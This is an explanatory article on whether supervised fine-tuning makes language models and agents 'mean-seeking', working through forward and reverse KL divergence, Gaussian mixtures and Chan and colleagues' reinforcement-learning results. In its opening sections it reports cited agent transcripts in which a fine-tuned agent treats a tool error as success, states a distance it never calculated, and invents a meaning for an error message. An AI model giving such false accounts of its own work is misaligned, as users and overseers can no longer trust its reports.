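# Mean-seeking in supervised fine-tuning, and why a model's advice can sound actionable while ignoring the state of the task

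## Supervised fine-tuning, agents and the claim about averaged outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a language model to make the outputs in a set of examples, called demonstrations, more probable. The model has already learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers use SFT to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, or into an agent, which acts in steps and receives an observation from its environment after each action. A common criticism is that the SFT training objective is "mean-seeking". Critics argue that the model averages over its demonstrations, so an agent trained this way gives fluent, safe-sounding instructions that do not depend on its situation.

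The criticism applies to behaviour like the following. An agent answers questions about places by calling the tools of a map database. A user asks which district a place is in. The agent calls the coordinate search, but the tool is no longer available, and the agent gets an error message with the name of a replacement. The agent then writes, "Coordinates retrieved. Next, pass them to the reverse-geocoding tool and read off the district."

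That reply is an illustration, but *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same error in an environment built on map data for Beijing. The paper reports that agents trained with SFT tend to take such a message as confirmation that the call succeeded. However, in the only transcript it prints of a fine-tuned agent meeting this error, the agent switches to the replacement tool. The clearest transcript of assumed success comes from a related test, in which the distance tool failed and had no substitute. The agent replied that it had calculated the distance and gave a figure of 10343.2.

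A reply like the illustrative one sounds actionable because it uses imperative verbs ("pass", "read off"), names the next step and the tool for it, and could go straight into a correctly formatted tool call. Someone who saw only the reply, and not the error above it, would have no reason to doubt it. But the search failed, so there are no coordinates to pass on. The agent would have written the same words if the search had worked.

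### How the training works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A demonstration for SFT consists of a prompt and the response that the developer wants. During training the model reads the prompt and the first part of the response, and it produces its probabilities for the next token. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token actually in the demonstration, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. It does this at every position in the response and adds up the results:

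L = −Σ log p(token | preceding text)

This sum is the loss. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly to lower it and moves on to more demonstrations.

Suppose a demonstrated response has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the tokens contribute about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61 to the loss, for a total of 2.41. The third token contributes most because it has the lowest probability. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the token's contribution falls to 0.22. The model's probability for the whole response is the product of the three original probabilities, 0.09, and −log 0.09 is also about 2.41. Lowering the total token loss therefore raises the probability of the whole demonstrated response.

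*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that this is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, the earlier stage on general text. Fine-tuning differs in its data and in which tokens count toward the loss. Developers usually leave out the prompt, so that the model learns to write responses rather than to predict what users will ask. They typically leave out the results that tools return as well, so only the tokens that the agent has to write contribute. The agent receives every error message in its demonstrations as input, but the loss contains no term for predicting one.

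### The agent and the state of its task

The program that runs an agent is a simple loop. The model receives a request and a list of tools, and it writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a call, the program executes it, adds the result to the text and hands the longer text back to the model. Lv and colleagues write the history at a given step as

h = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …)

where q is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed. The rule that gives a probability to each possible action after a history is the agent's policy, π(a | h). In a language-model agent, the policy is the model.

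*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) applies the same vocabulary to single tokens. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. Nothing unexpected can happen within a reply, since the model writes all of it. The environment changes the state between replies, when it returns a tool result that the model did not write.

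The SFT loss for an agent has a place for that result. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, treats every step of a recorded task as a training example of its own. The model receives the instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and the loss for the step is

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens of the response, current screen, history, instruction)

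The formula conditions the response on the screen, so the screen can influence every token of the response. We would have to test whether it does after training.

The task state is the set of facts that determine which action is right at a given step. In the map example, the facts are that the coordinate search is no longer available, a replacement exists, and no coordinates have been returned. An agent never receives the task state directly and has to infer it from the history, which in this example is enough to establish all three facts.

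An output is grounded if it changes when the task state changes in a way that matters. One way to test this is to keep the request and all the earlier steps the same, replace the error with a successful result, and compare what the agent does next. A grounded agent continues the plan after the success and drops it after the error. It should also act the same way when only something irrelevant differs, such as the text format of the coordinates.

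An output can mention an observation without being grounded in it, because the action it proposes may have no sensible connection with what the observation requires. In another transcript from Lv and colleagues, the fine-tuned agent called the distance tool with mode 2 and got an error because the tool now required "mode 3". The agent should have repeated the call with mode 3. Instead, it reported the new number correctly, made up a meaning for it (that one of the two places was now a "sub-point" of the other) and moved on to looking up a name by telephone number.

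Lambert introduces the term "policy" with a thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F, so its action depends on the relevant fact, the temperature. A heater on a timer also has a policy, and on a typical winter day it might run at much the same hours. But if an open window cools the room, only the thermostat will run the heater for longer. The timer is open-loop, meaning it follows a fixed plan that no observation can alter.

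Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative to SFT, trains on scored attempts. The model attempts the task, calling tools and receiving their output, and a program or another model scores the final result. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and, in most versions, those in low-scoring attempts less probable. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, the score was 0.8 times the correctness of the answer plus 0.2 times the correctness of the format. The model is never shown the right step, but its attempts contain its own mistakes and the environment's responses to them, which polished demonstrations may not.

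### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The argument that SFT averages rests on a fact about its loss, and stating that fact requires a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is such a measure. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally gives a different value when they change places. Let q be the target, here the distribution of responses that demonstrators write, and let p be the model's distribution. The forward KL divergence is

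KL(q || p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

and the reverse KL divergence is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where each sum runs over all possible responses y. The forward version weights every response by how often demonstrators give it, so it is large when the target has probability somewhere and the model has little. The reverse version weights by how often the model gives the response. It is large when the model puts probability where the target has little.

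In the retired-tool example, half of the demonstrators might call the replacement while the other half tell the user what has happened and ask whether to go on. If a model gives the first response 99% of the time and the second 1%, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse divergence is only 0.64. If the model never gives the second response, the forward divergence is infinite, while the reverse is log 2, or about 0.69. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for any group of responses that has some probability in the data, the forward divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for that group approaches zero.

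The model could also make the opposite mistake, giving each of the two good responses a probability of 40% and the remaining 20% to a reply that assumes the search worked, which no demonstrator ever wrote. The reverse divergence is then infinite, but the forward divergence is only 0.22, because the bad reply affects it only by taking probability away from the two good ones.

Forward KL encourages what Sun calls mass-covering, which means giving probability to every answer the target contains. Reverse KL encourages mode-seeking, where the model concentrates on one of the likely answers and may drop the others. Mean-seeking differs from both, because the model settles between several good answers when it cannot represent them separately.

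The link to SFT follows in three lines, where E is the average over the demonstrations, x is everything the model reads before it responds, and y is the response.

KL(q || p) = E[log q(y | x)] − E[log p(y | x)]

KL(q || p) = −H(q) + E[−log p(y | x)]

KL(q || p) = constant + average SFT loss

H(q) is the entropy of the demonstrations, which measures how much responses to the same prompt vary. It depends on the people who wrote them, not on the model's parameters. The other term is the negative log-probability of the whole response, which is the token-by-token sum from before. The loss and the forward divergence therefore differ by a fixed amount, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. Lambert and Sun both derive this result. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Chan and colleagues (2022) with the contrast between maximum likelihood as a forward-KL objective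 and a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm as a reverse-KL one.

The average in these lines covers only the prompts and histories that occur in the demonstrations. For an agent, the forward divergence therefore measures agreement with the demonstrators only in the situations they recorded.

A similar derivation applies to a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the developer adds a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Lambert shows that optimising this objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution. The target multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It therefore favours high-reward responses more than the starting model does, and uses no demonstrations.

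### Two assertions in one claim

The criticism of SFT is roughly that it minimises forward KL, so the model averages over its demonstrations. On this view, an average of advice from many situations fits none of them, so the agent gives sensible-sounding instructions and carries on past the error. This argument combines two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that SFT averages. According to this claim, when the demonstrations contain several good continuations of the same history, such as calling the replacement tool or consulting the user, the fine-tuned model settles on something between them instead of producing sometimes one and sometimes the other. To check this, one would collect many outputs for that history and look for responses that match none of the demonstrated ones and lie between them. "Between" has an obvious meaning for steering angles, but one would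 first have to define it for sentences or tool calls.

The second assertion is that averaging detaches the output from the task state. A single history cannot settle this. It takes a pair that differ in the fact that decides the right action, with the claim predicting that

π(a | h, error) ≈ π(a | h, success)

Finding such a pair would show that the agent's output is not grounded, but further evidence would be needed to support the claim that averaging was the cause.

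An agent can average its demonstrations without ignoring the task state, or the reverse. A model might blend the two good responses to the error into a muddled compromise but never write that compromise after a search that worked, so its output would still depend on the state. Or an agent might reproduce one demonstrated plan exactly, without blending, and keep to it whatever the tools return. Lv and colleagues describe their fine-tuned agents in roughly this second way, as resembling an open-loop policy. They suspect the cause is the demonstrations, which were clean runs in which every observation confirmed the action before it.

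## How maximum likelihood produces an average when the model is too simple

The assertion that SFT averages has a sound mathematical result behind it, about models that cannot reproduce their target. The usual illustration uses numbers instead of text. Suppose half of the demonstrated outputs cluster around −3 and half around +3, and each cluster follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The target is then

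q(x) = ½ N(x; −3, 1) + ½ N(x; 3, 1)

where N(x; m, v) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the square of the standard deviation. The heights are probability densities, and integrals replace the sums in the two KL formulas. The model, p(x) = N(x; m, v), may use only one bell curve. Training can shift the curve by changing m and widen or narrow it by changing v, but no setting gives it a second peak.

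### Forward KL puts the curve in the middle

As with text, the forward divergence is a constant plus the average of −log p(x) over the demonstrations. For a bell curve that average is

average loss = ½ log(2πv) + E[(x − m)²] / 2v

The expectation is the average squared distance between the demonstrated values and m. It has two parts: the variance of the target, and the squared distance from the target's mean to m. The target's mean is 0. Its variance is 1 + 9 = 10, where the 1 comes from the spread within each peak and the 9 from the distance between each peak's centre and 0. So

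average loss = ½ log(2πv) + (10 + m²) / 2v

The best m is 0, whatever the width. With m at 0, setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

1/(2v) − 10/(2v²) = 0, so v = 10

The best single curve therefore has the same mean and variance as the target. Mean and variance are examples of moments, so this result is called moment matching. UBC's *Stat 521A Lecture 6* gives the general theorem for the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes bell curves. If a member of the family has the same averages as the target for a fixed list of features (x and x² for a bell curve), that member minimises the forward divergence.

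The fitted model's most likely output is 0, a value that the demonstrators almost never produce. The model's density at 0 is about 0.126, roughly 28 times the target's density of about 0.004. About a quarter of the model's outputs fall within 1 of zero, compared with 2.3% of the demonstrations.

This fit has the lowest forward divergence because the expression inside the divergence, q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)], weights the logarithm by the target's density, q(x). If we move the curve onto the right-hand peak, with mean 3 and variance 1, the target's density at −3 is about 0.2 and the model's is about 6 billionths, so the logarithm is about 17. Half of all demonstrations lie around −3, and the forward divergence comes to 8.31, compared with 0.46 for the wide curve. The wide curve is much too high at 0, but this error adds little to the divergence because the target's density there is only 0.004.

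Forward KL heavily penalizes leaving out either peak, so the fitted model covers both, which is called mass-covering. A single bell curve can do this only by putting its highest point between the peaks, so it produces an average, which is called mean-seeking.

### Reverse KL usually puts it on one peak

The reverse divergence weights log [p(x) / q(x)] by the model's own density, so the wide curve's error at 0, where the logarithm is about 3.35, counts heavily. A curve on the right-hand peak avoids the gap. Nearly everywhere this curve has density, the target is half as high, because the target gives each peak half its weight. The logarithm is therefore close to log 2, about 0.69, and so is the whole divergence. The left-hand peak adds nothing, because the model's density there is practically zero.

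| Model's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when the target's peaks do not overlap, a model that matches one peak has a reverse divergence of exactly −log of that peak's share of the target. If the right-hand peak had 90% of the demonstrations, the divergence would be 0.11 for matching that peak and 2.30 for matching the other. Training may still end on the smaller peak. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) explains that, for a similar two-peak target, each peak is a local minimum of the reverse divergence, so small steps downhill can stop at either.

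Reverse KL can also average when the peaks are close together. In an experiment in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024), the bell curve fitted with reverse KL lay midway between two peaks until they were about 5 apart, then settled on one of them. This threshold grew with the width of the peaks. The peaks in our example are 6 apart, and the best curve centred at 0 has a reverse divergence of about 0.84, not far above the 0.69 for a curve on one peak. "Mode-seeking" therefore reliably describes reverse KL only when the peaks are well separated.

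### Squared error predicts the conditional mean

Many models produce a single number for each input, and developers train them to reduce the squared difference from the demonstrated number. This is maximum likelihood too, with a bell curve of fixed width around the prediction. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derives what such training aims at. For an input x, a prediction f and a demonstrated value t,

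E[(f − t)² | x] = (f − E[t | x])² + variance of t given x

Only the first term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when f equals the average of the demonstrated values for that input. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the trained network therefore predicts this conditional mean. The mean is a good answer when the demonstrated values scatter around one correct value, but it may be wrong when an input has several correct answers.

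Bishop showed how averaging causes errors in a simulated robot arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 long. The network received a position for the arm's tip and had to output the two joint angles that would put it there. The arm can reach many positions in two ways, with the elbow up or down, and the 1,000 training examples included both. The two correct elbow angles always average to 180 degrees, which is a straight arm. The network output this average for these positions, so the tip went to the outer edge of its range instead of the requested position.

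Images blur for the same reason. If a ball in a video might roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two possible frames, with a faint ball in each place. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) repeats Goodfellow's (2016) suggestion that mean matching may explain why models trained by maximum likelihood produce poor images.

In the best-known example, from *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019), an expert driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner is trained by behaviour cloning, the robotics term for supervised training on demonstrated actions. Its policy is a bell curve of fixed width, so it steers between the two routes and hits the obstacle. Ke and colleagues argue that imitating either route would be enough, and they recommend reverse KL because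 it makes the learner settle on one.

The steering example is the best case for the critics of SFT, because averaging there can make the action ignore the situation. If left and right turns are equally common and equally sharp, they average to straight ahead, which is also how the expert drives on an empty road, so the learner would act the same with and without the obstacle. The elbow of Bishop's robot arm is similar, since its average angle is 180 degrees for every position that has two solutions. But this only happens when the good answers cancel out. If two-thirds of the drivers went left, the average would veer left, and the obstacle would still affect the steering. A conditional mean averages over answers to one input, not over different inputs, so it usually changes when the input does. The average angle of the arm's other joint, for example, depends on the requested position.

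It is also unclear how often averaging limits robots' performance. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared generative robot policies with other policies on common behaviour-cloning benchmarks. Generative policies sample an action from a learned distribution, so they can represent several good actions, but the paper found that this ability did not explain their success. A two-step regression policy that did not try to model the whole distribution essentially matched one of the leading generative methods. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that the need to represent several actions varies within a task. A robot needs to do so at a fork between two routes, but it loses little by averaging where all the demonstrations agree.

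### Where the terms come from

Bishop's 1994 report contains the averaging result but not the later vocabulary. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) fitted one bell curve to a mixture of two and described reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and "zero-forcing". Minka also took the terms "inclusive" for forward KL and "exclusive" for reverse KL from Frey and colleagues (2000).

Later authors usually cite two textbooks. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, call it "well-known" that forward KL causes mean-seeking and reverse KL mode-seeking behaviour, and they credit Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). They cite Koller and Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009) for moment matching. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) brought the contrast to learning from demonstrations.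 It cites Bishop for the names "M-projection" (moment projection), which minimises forward KL, and "I-projection" (information projection), which minimises reverse KL. It describes the M-projection as averaging over the modes and adds that maximum likelihood is a way to carry it out.

Much of this work came from people who wanted to replace a complicated distribution with a simple one they could compute with, and who didn't expect the two to match. Minka's account begins by requiring the approximation to come from a simple family, such as bell curves. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) keeps this restriction by tying mean-seeking to matching moments within Gaussian families. The shorthand "forward KL is mean-seeking" omits the restriction, so someone who reads it in a discussion of SFT could easily think that the loss alone causes averaging.

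### When the model can represent the target

If the model can reproduce the target exactly, doing so brings both forward and reverse KL to zero, and nothing is averaged. Chan and colleagues state that in reinforcement learning, the two divergences have the same solution if the policy can represent the target, and make different trade-offs if it cannot.

In the two-peak example, the model stops averaging the peaks if it can use two bell curves, because minimizing forward KL then puts one on each peak. The average loss falls from 2.57 to 2.11, the entropy of the target, and the forward divergence falls from 0.46 to zero. The model now produces values near 0 as rarely as the demonstrators do.

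Bishop made this change for the robot arm by training a mixture density network on the same examples. It output the centres, widths and weights of two bell curves instead of one pair of joint angles. The typical distance between the requested and actual positions of the tip fell from 0.0578 to 0.0053. Both networks learned by maximum likelihood, so the choice between forward and reverse KL cannot explain the difference. The richer output explains it, provided that the controller uses one of the two curves. If the controller used the mean of the whole mixture, the arm would be straight again.

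Bishop shows that when the targets are categories, the conditional average is the probability of each category, so choosing from a list doesn't require a mixture of bell curves. If we code "left" as (1, 0) and "right" as (0, 1), an even split averages to (0.5, 0.5). A model that samples from those probabilities goes left half the time and right half the time, and has no option in between.

Blending can return when a model has to make several choices and cannot represent how they depend on each other. In an example from Minka, two variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, but the model has to treat them as independent. Minimising forward KL gives each variable the right probabilities separately, but the model then makes them unequal 37.5% of the time, which never happens in the target. Minimising reverse KL makes both of them 1 every time. Whether a language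 model averages therefore depends on which distributions over whole responses it can represent, not just on the fact that text consists of discrete tokens.

A model that meets the condition can still lose behaviours. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that is a mixture of bell curves, trained on data from only some of them. At the minimum of forward KL, the model puts all its probability on the components that appear in the data. It does not blend those components, but it loses any earlier behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations.

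## What Chan and colleagues found about forward and reverse KL

A citation of "Chan et al." for the mean-seeking claim most likely refers to *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, judging by the paper's authors and wording. Chan and colleagues use the term "mean-seeking" but treat the behaviour as well known. They designed one experiment to test for it, and they use the behaviour to help explain their results. They mainly study reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a policy by moving it toward a better one, and they ask what happens when the distance between the two policies is measured with forward or reverse KL. Their experiments don't involve language models or demonstrations.

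The work began as Chan's 2020 master's thesis at the University of Alberta. Chan and colleagues posted the paper online in July 2021 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022, so citations dated 2021 and 2022 refer to the same work.

### A target built from action values

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms alternate between two steps. The first estimates the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. The second changes the policy to favour actions with high values. Chan and colleagues call this step greedification, because a greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value.

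Greedification is easy when there are only a few actions to compare. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, finding the best one is a search problem in itself, and the policy usually has to be a simple shape such as a bell curve. The algorithm can then set up a target policy and move the actual policy closer to it. Chan and colleagues use the Boltzmann distribution as the target:

B(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Z(s)

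Z(s) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The temperature, τ, controls how much more probability the target gives to better actions. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, the better one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% at 0.1. For a given set of action values, the target maximizes the expected value in each state plus a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which is higher when choices are more varied. If the values are those of the current policy and include future bonuses, switching to the target gives a policy at least as good as the current one, but not necessarily the best possible.

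The target in SFT is whatever the demonstrators did. If they often make a certain mistake, a model that matches the target will make it too. The Boltzmann target instead gives an action little probability when its estimated value is low, and it changes whenever the estimates do. It is closer to the target in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also contains an exponential of the reward.

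Chan and colleagues compare four objectives: the forward and reverse KL divergences between the policy π and the target B, and a "hard" version of each, which they derive by letting the temperature go to zero so that the entropy bonus disappears. The table covers a single state. In it, a* is an action with the highest value, and n is the number of such actions.

| Objective | What training minimises | What it resembles |
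|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | KL(π ‖ B) | Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm with an entropy bonus |
| Hard reverse KL | −Σ π(a) Q(a) | Basic actor-critic algorithms |
| Forward KL | KL(B ‖ π) | Classification where B gives the probability of each label |
| Hard forward KL | −(1/n) Σ log π(a*) | Classification where the best actions are the correct labels |

The last row is the main connection to SFT. When there is one best action, the hard forward KL is −log π(a*). The SFT loss for one token has the same form, with the demonstrated token in place of a*. Chan and colleagues note that the hard forward KL resembles the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. In an appendix, they add that maximum-likelihood training is a hard forward KL, and that Ghasemipour and colleagues (2020) showed that behaviour cloning reduces a forward KL between policies. The paper therefore supports the statement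 that SFT has a forward-KL objective, but it does not test SFT.

### What a lower divergence guarantees

The theoretical part of the paper asks whether a policy gets better when its divergence from the target falls. "Better" here refers to the soft value, which is the expected reward plus the entropy bonus. For a single decision, rearranging the definition of reverse KL gives

soft value = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ B)

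The policy doesn't affect Z, so any reduction in reverse KL raises the soft value by τ times that amount. Proposition 8 extends this to tasks with many steps:

soft value of new policy − soft value of old policy = τ / (1 − γ) × average reduction in reverse KL

A new policy is at least as good as the old one exactly when its reverse KL to a target built from the old policy's action values is no higher than the old policy's, averaged over the states the new policy visits. An earlier result by Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) required that the reverse KL not rise in any state.

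A real algorithm has data from the states its old policy visited, and its action values are estimates. Chan and colleagues also prove weaker guarantees for these conditions. The proof for data from the old policy's states requires a limit on how far the policy moves in one update. When action values are estimated, the reduction in reverse KL must outweigh the estimation error.

Forward KL has no equivalent guarantee. Proposition 13 shows that a new policy can have a lower forward KL than the old one in every state and still be worse. The proof uses one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and −1. The old policy almost always takes the good action, and the new policy almost always takes the bad one. But the target gives the bad action some probability, so the old policy's forward KL grows without limit as its probability of taking that action approaches zero. The new policy gives both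 actions enough probability to keep its forward KL finite.

The same effect appears when the target takes the better action 70% of the time. If the temperature is 1 and the worse action has a value of 0, the better action must have a value of about 0.85.

| Policy | Probability of better action | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.999999 | 3.53 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| New | 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
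| Target | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

Forward KL falls by more than two-thirds while the soft value halves. The 0.44 drop in soft value equals the rise in reverse KL (before rounding), as Proposition 8 implies. The expected reward without the bonus falls even further, from 0.85 to 0.08. Nearly all of the old policy's forward KL comes from the worse action, which the target takes 30% of the time and the old policy takes once in a million.

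The same arithmetic would apply if the 70% and 30% came from demonstrators, so a model with a lower SFT loss can be worse at its task. But this example doesn't involve averaging, because a policy over two actions can match the target exactly, and training to the minimum of forward KL would make it do so. The policy also gets worse only if it jumps past the target. Both divergences fall steadily as the probability of the better action falls from 0.999999 to 0.7, so a series of small steps would have improved the policy. Chan and colleagues do hypothesize that mean-seeking helps explain when a lower forward KL fails to improve a policy.

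Proposition 14 shows that a large enough reduction in forward KL does guarantee improvement if the number of actions is finite. The proof uses the new policy's forward KL to put an upper limit on its reverse KL, then requires this limit to be no higher than the old policy's reverse KL. For a single state, the reduction must be at least

KL(B ‖ π_old) − ½ [(τ / M)(KL(π_old ‖ B) − C)]²

where M is the largest action value, ignoring signs, and C is the cross-entropy −Σ B(a) log π_old(a). The first term is the largest reduction possible, which would take the policy all the way to the target. The squared term is how far short of that the policy may stop. The result applies only if the old policy's reverse KL is at least as large as C, and in the version for several states, forward KL may not rise in any of them. In the 70/30 example, C is 4.14 and the reverse KL is 0.36, so the proposition gives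 no guarantee.

Chan and colleagues tested how strict the requirement is in a simulated choice among five actions. They varied the temperature and the starting policy, which ranged from random to almost identical to the target. At many temperatures, the policy had to move nearly all the way to the target before the guarantee applied. They describe the bound as very conservative, so forward KL may often improve a policy even when the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

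They derive a second upper limit on reverse KL by multiplying forward KL by a factor that depends on the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the target's. In the 70/30 example, this limit falls from about 4.0 to 1.5 between the old and new policies even though reverse KL more than doubles, so a falling limit is not evidence of a better policy.

### Experiments with continuous actions

The experiment closest to the usual picture of mean-seeking is the Bimodal Bandit. The agent makes one decision, choosing a number a between −1 and 1, and receives the reward

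Q(a) = exp(−½((2a + 1) / 0.2)²) + 1.5 exp(−½((2a − 1) / 0.2)²)

The reward has a peak of 1 at −0.5 and another of 1.5 at 0.5, and it is almost zero halfway between them. The policy is a single bell curve squeezed into the allowed range, so it cannot match both peaks. Chan and colleagues mapped each divergence over a range of means and widths for the curve, at five temperatures.

Forward KL had one minimum, so training should reach the same policy from most starting points. Reverse KL had two, so some starting points could leave the policy on the lower peak. As the temperature rose, however, the best policy under forward KL moved toward 0, and so away from the good actions, sooner than it did under reverse KL.

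Much of this movement comes from the target itself. Its average action is about 0.49 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.4 and 0.05 at 1. At 0.1, more than 99% of the target's probability is on the higher peak, so the average is close to that peak. At 0.4, both peaks have enough probability to affect the average, and the average action earns a reward of only about 0.02, which is the mean-seeking failure that critics of SFT have in mind. At 1, about two-thirds of the target's probability is spread evenly over the actions, regardless of reward. The best policy under reverse KL also reached 0 at high temperatures, because concentrating on one peak would have lost too much entropy.

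Switch-Stay is a task with two states, in which a short-term loss leads to a long-term gain. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it stays in the first state and 2 each time it stays in the second. Switching from the first to the second gives a reward of −1, and switching back gives 0. With γ at 0.9, staying in the first state forever gives a discounted return of 10, while switching once and then staying gives 17. Any action above 0 counts as "switch" and any other as "stay".

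Chan and colleagues ran training 1,000 times for each objective and temperature, with 500 gradient steps per run. Reverse KL converged slightly faster and usually ended closer to the best policy than forward KL did, although at zero temperature some reverse-KL runs got stuck on poor policies. The forward-KL policies had wider bell curves, so the agent chose more randomly. Chan and colleagues call this extra randomness consistent with mean-seeking, but the policy has no two separate good actions to settle between. In a given state, every "switch" action has the same value, and so does every "stay" action, which makes the target a high plateau beside a low one. A wide curve gives too much probability to the low plateau.

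Chan and colleagues first ran this experiment with each update calculated almost exactly by numerical integration. They then repeated it with updates estimated from 10 or 500 sampled actions, which is closer to how most algorithms work. The results under reverse KL became much more scattered, especially with 10 samples, and some runs ended on poor policies that had not appeared before. The results under forward KL changed relatively little. The best policy under forward KL was still worse than the best under reverse KL, but training reached it more reliably.

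A wide policy helped in the Misleading Maze. The maze had two exits, and the nearer gave a reward of 1,000 while the farther gave 100,000. Each ordinary step carried a penalty of 1 and each collision a penalty of 10. Neural networks represented the policy and the action values, and the policy was again a bell curve. Chan and colleagues counted how often the agent found the better exit, averaging over 30 runs. They concluded that the agent seemed to explore more with forward KL than with reverse KL, and to be a little less sensitive to the temperature.

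They had predicted this, reasoning that forward KL makes a policy commit more slowly to actions that look good under early, possibly wrong estimates. At a temperature of 100, forward-KL policies often reached the better exit after two million steps, but the extra exploration meant they still moved very randomly. Chan and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature during training. At least in this maze, forward KL made the agent's behaviour more varied, whereas critics of SFT blame forward KL for uniform advice.

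### Discrete actions and standard benchmarks

The differences between forward and reverse KL nearly disappeared when the agent chose from a list of actions. Chan and colleagues gave the agent's policy a softmax output, which turns a score for each action into a probability. They found no significant differences in the discrete version of Switch-Stay, and exploration in a discrete maze was very similar. Eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, including five simplified Atari games, also showed almost no difference.

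Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally well on the four continuous benchmarks, which simulated physical systems such as a pendulum and a running robot. In the few cases where they differed, forward KL did slightly better. Chan and colleagues ran each combination of learning rate and temperature 30 times and summarised the best-performing fifth of the combinations. Summarising only the best combinations could hide a difference in how hard the two objectives are to tune, but the curves of performance against learning rate were also nearly the same. Temperature and learning rate mattered much more than the choice of divergence.

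Chan and colleagues suggest that the action values in the benchmarks may have had only one peak, which a bell curve can match reasonably well. Their other explanation is that a softmax policy can represent several peaks, so it need not put its probability between them. They did not test either explanation on benchmarks that require several distinct good actions, but they name such a comparison as a next step. Language models also choose tokens with a softmax, so the experiments with discrete actions are more relevant to SFT than those with bell curves.

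Two objectives with the same best policy can change a model differently during training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) analyses a model with a separate adjustable score for each option. Forward and reverse KL should both eventually bring this model to the target, but in the analysis reverse KL shifts probability more aggressively on the way.

Forward KL would, however, restore an action much faster than reverse KL if the starting policy had nearly stopped taking it. In the 70/30 example, the old policy takes the worse action once in a million times, far less often than the target does. The gradient of forward KL pushes that action's score up with a strength of 0.3. The gradient of reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of about 0.00001, because it includes the policy's tiny probability of taking the action as a factor.

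The choice between forward and reverse KL also arises with flexible models of continuous actions. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) trains diffusion and flow models, which can represent distributions with several peaks, toward a similar target based on action values. According to the paper, this flexibility should reduce the mode-covering and mode-seeking tendencies, but the two objectives may still perform differently in practice.

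Chan and colleagues write that they "did not advocate for either" divergence. In their theory, reverse KL has the stronger guarantee of improvement. In their experiments, forward KL had some advantages, including a smoother loss surface and tolerance of noisy updates. They call forward KL a promising direction for further work.

### What citations of the paper can support

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* fairly cites Chan and colleagues on which divergence corresponds to each training objective. They show that the basic actor-critic update follows the gradient of the hard reverse KL, and they group maximum likelihood with the hard forward KL. The citation does not attribute any claim about averaged outputs to them.

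Other works cite different sources for how the two divergences behave. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026), which trains language models on their own outputs, calls forward KL "mode covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", citing Minka. *Revisiting Generative Policies* cites Murphy (2023). Sun, whose paper is about SFT itself, describes the objective as mass-covering. None of these descriptions includes the claim that a model trained with forward KL must blend the answers it covers.

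*A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), a paper on advertising agents, also writes the SFT loss as a forward divergence from the teacher that supplied the demonstrations. It considers this objective appropriate when the teacher reliably covers the desired behaviour, but criticises SFT because it cannot directly reward successful behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations. This problem can arise without any averaging. For example, an agent's demonstrations might not include a good response to a retired tool.

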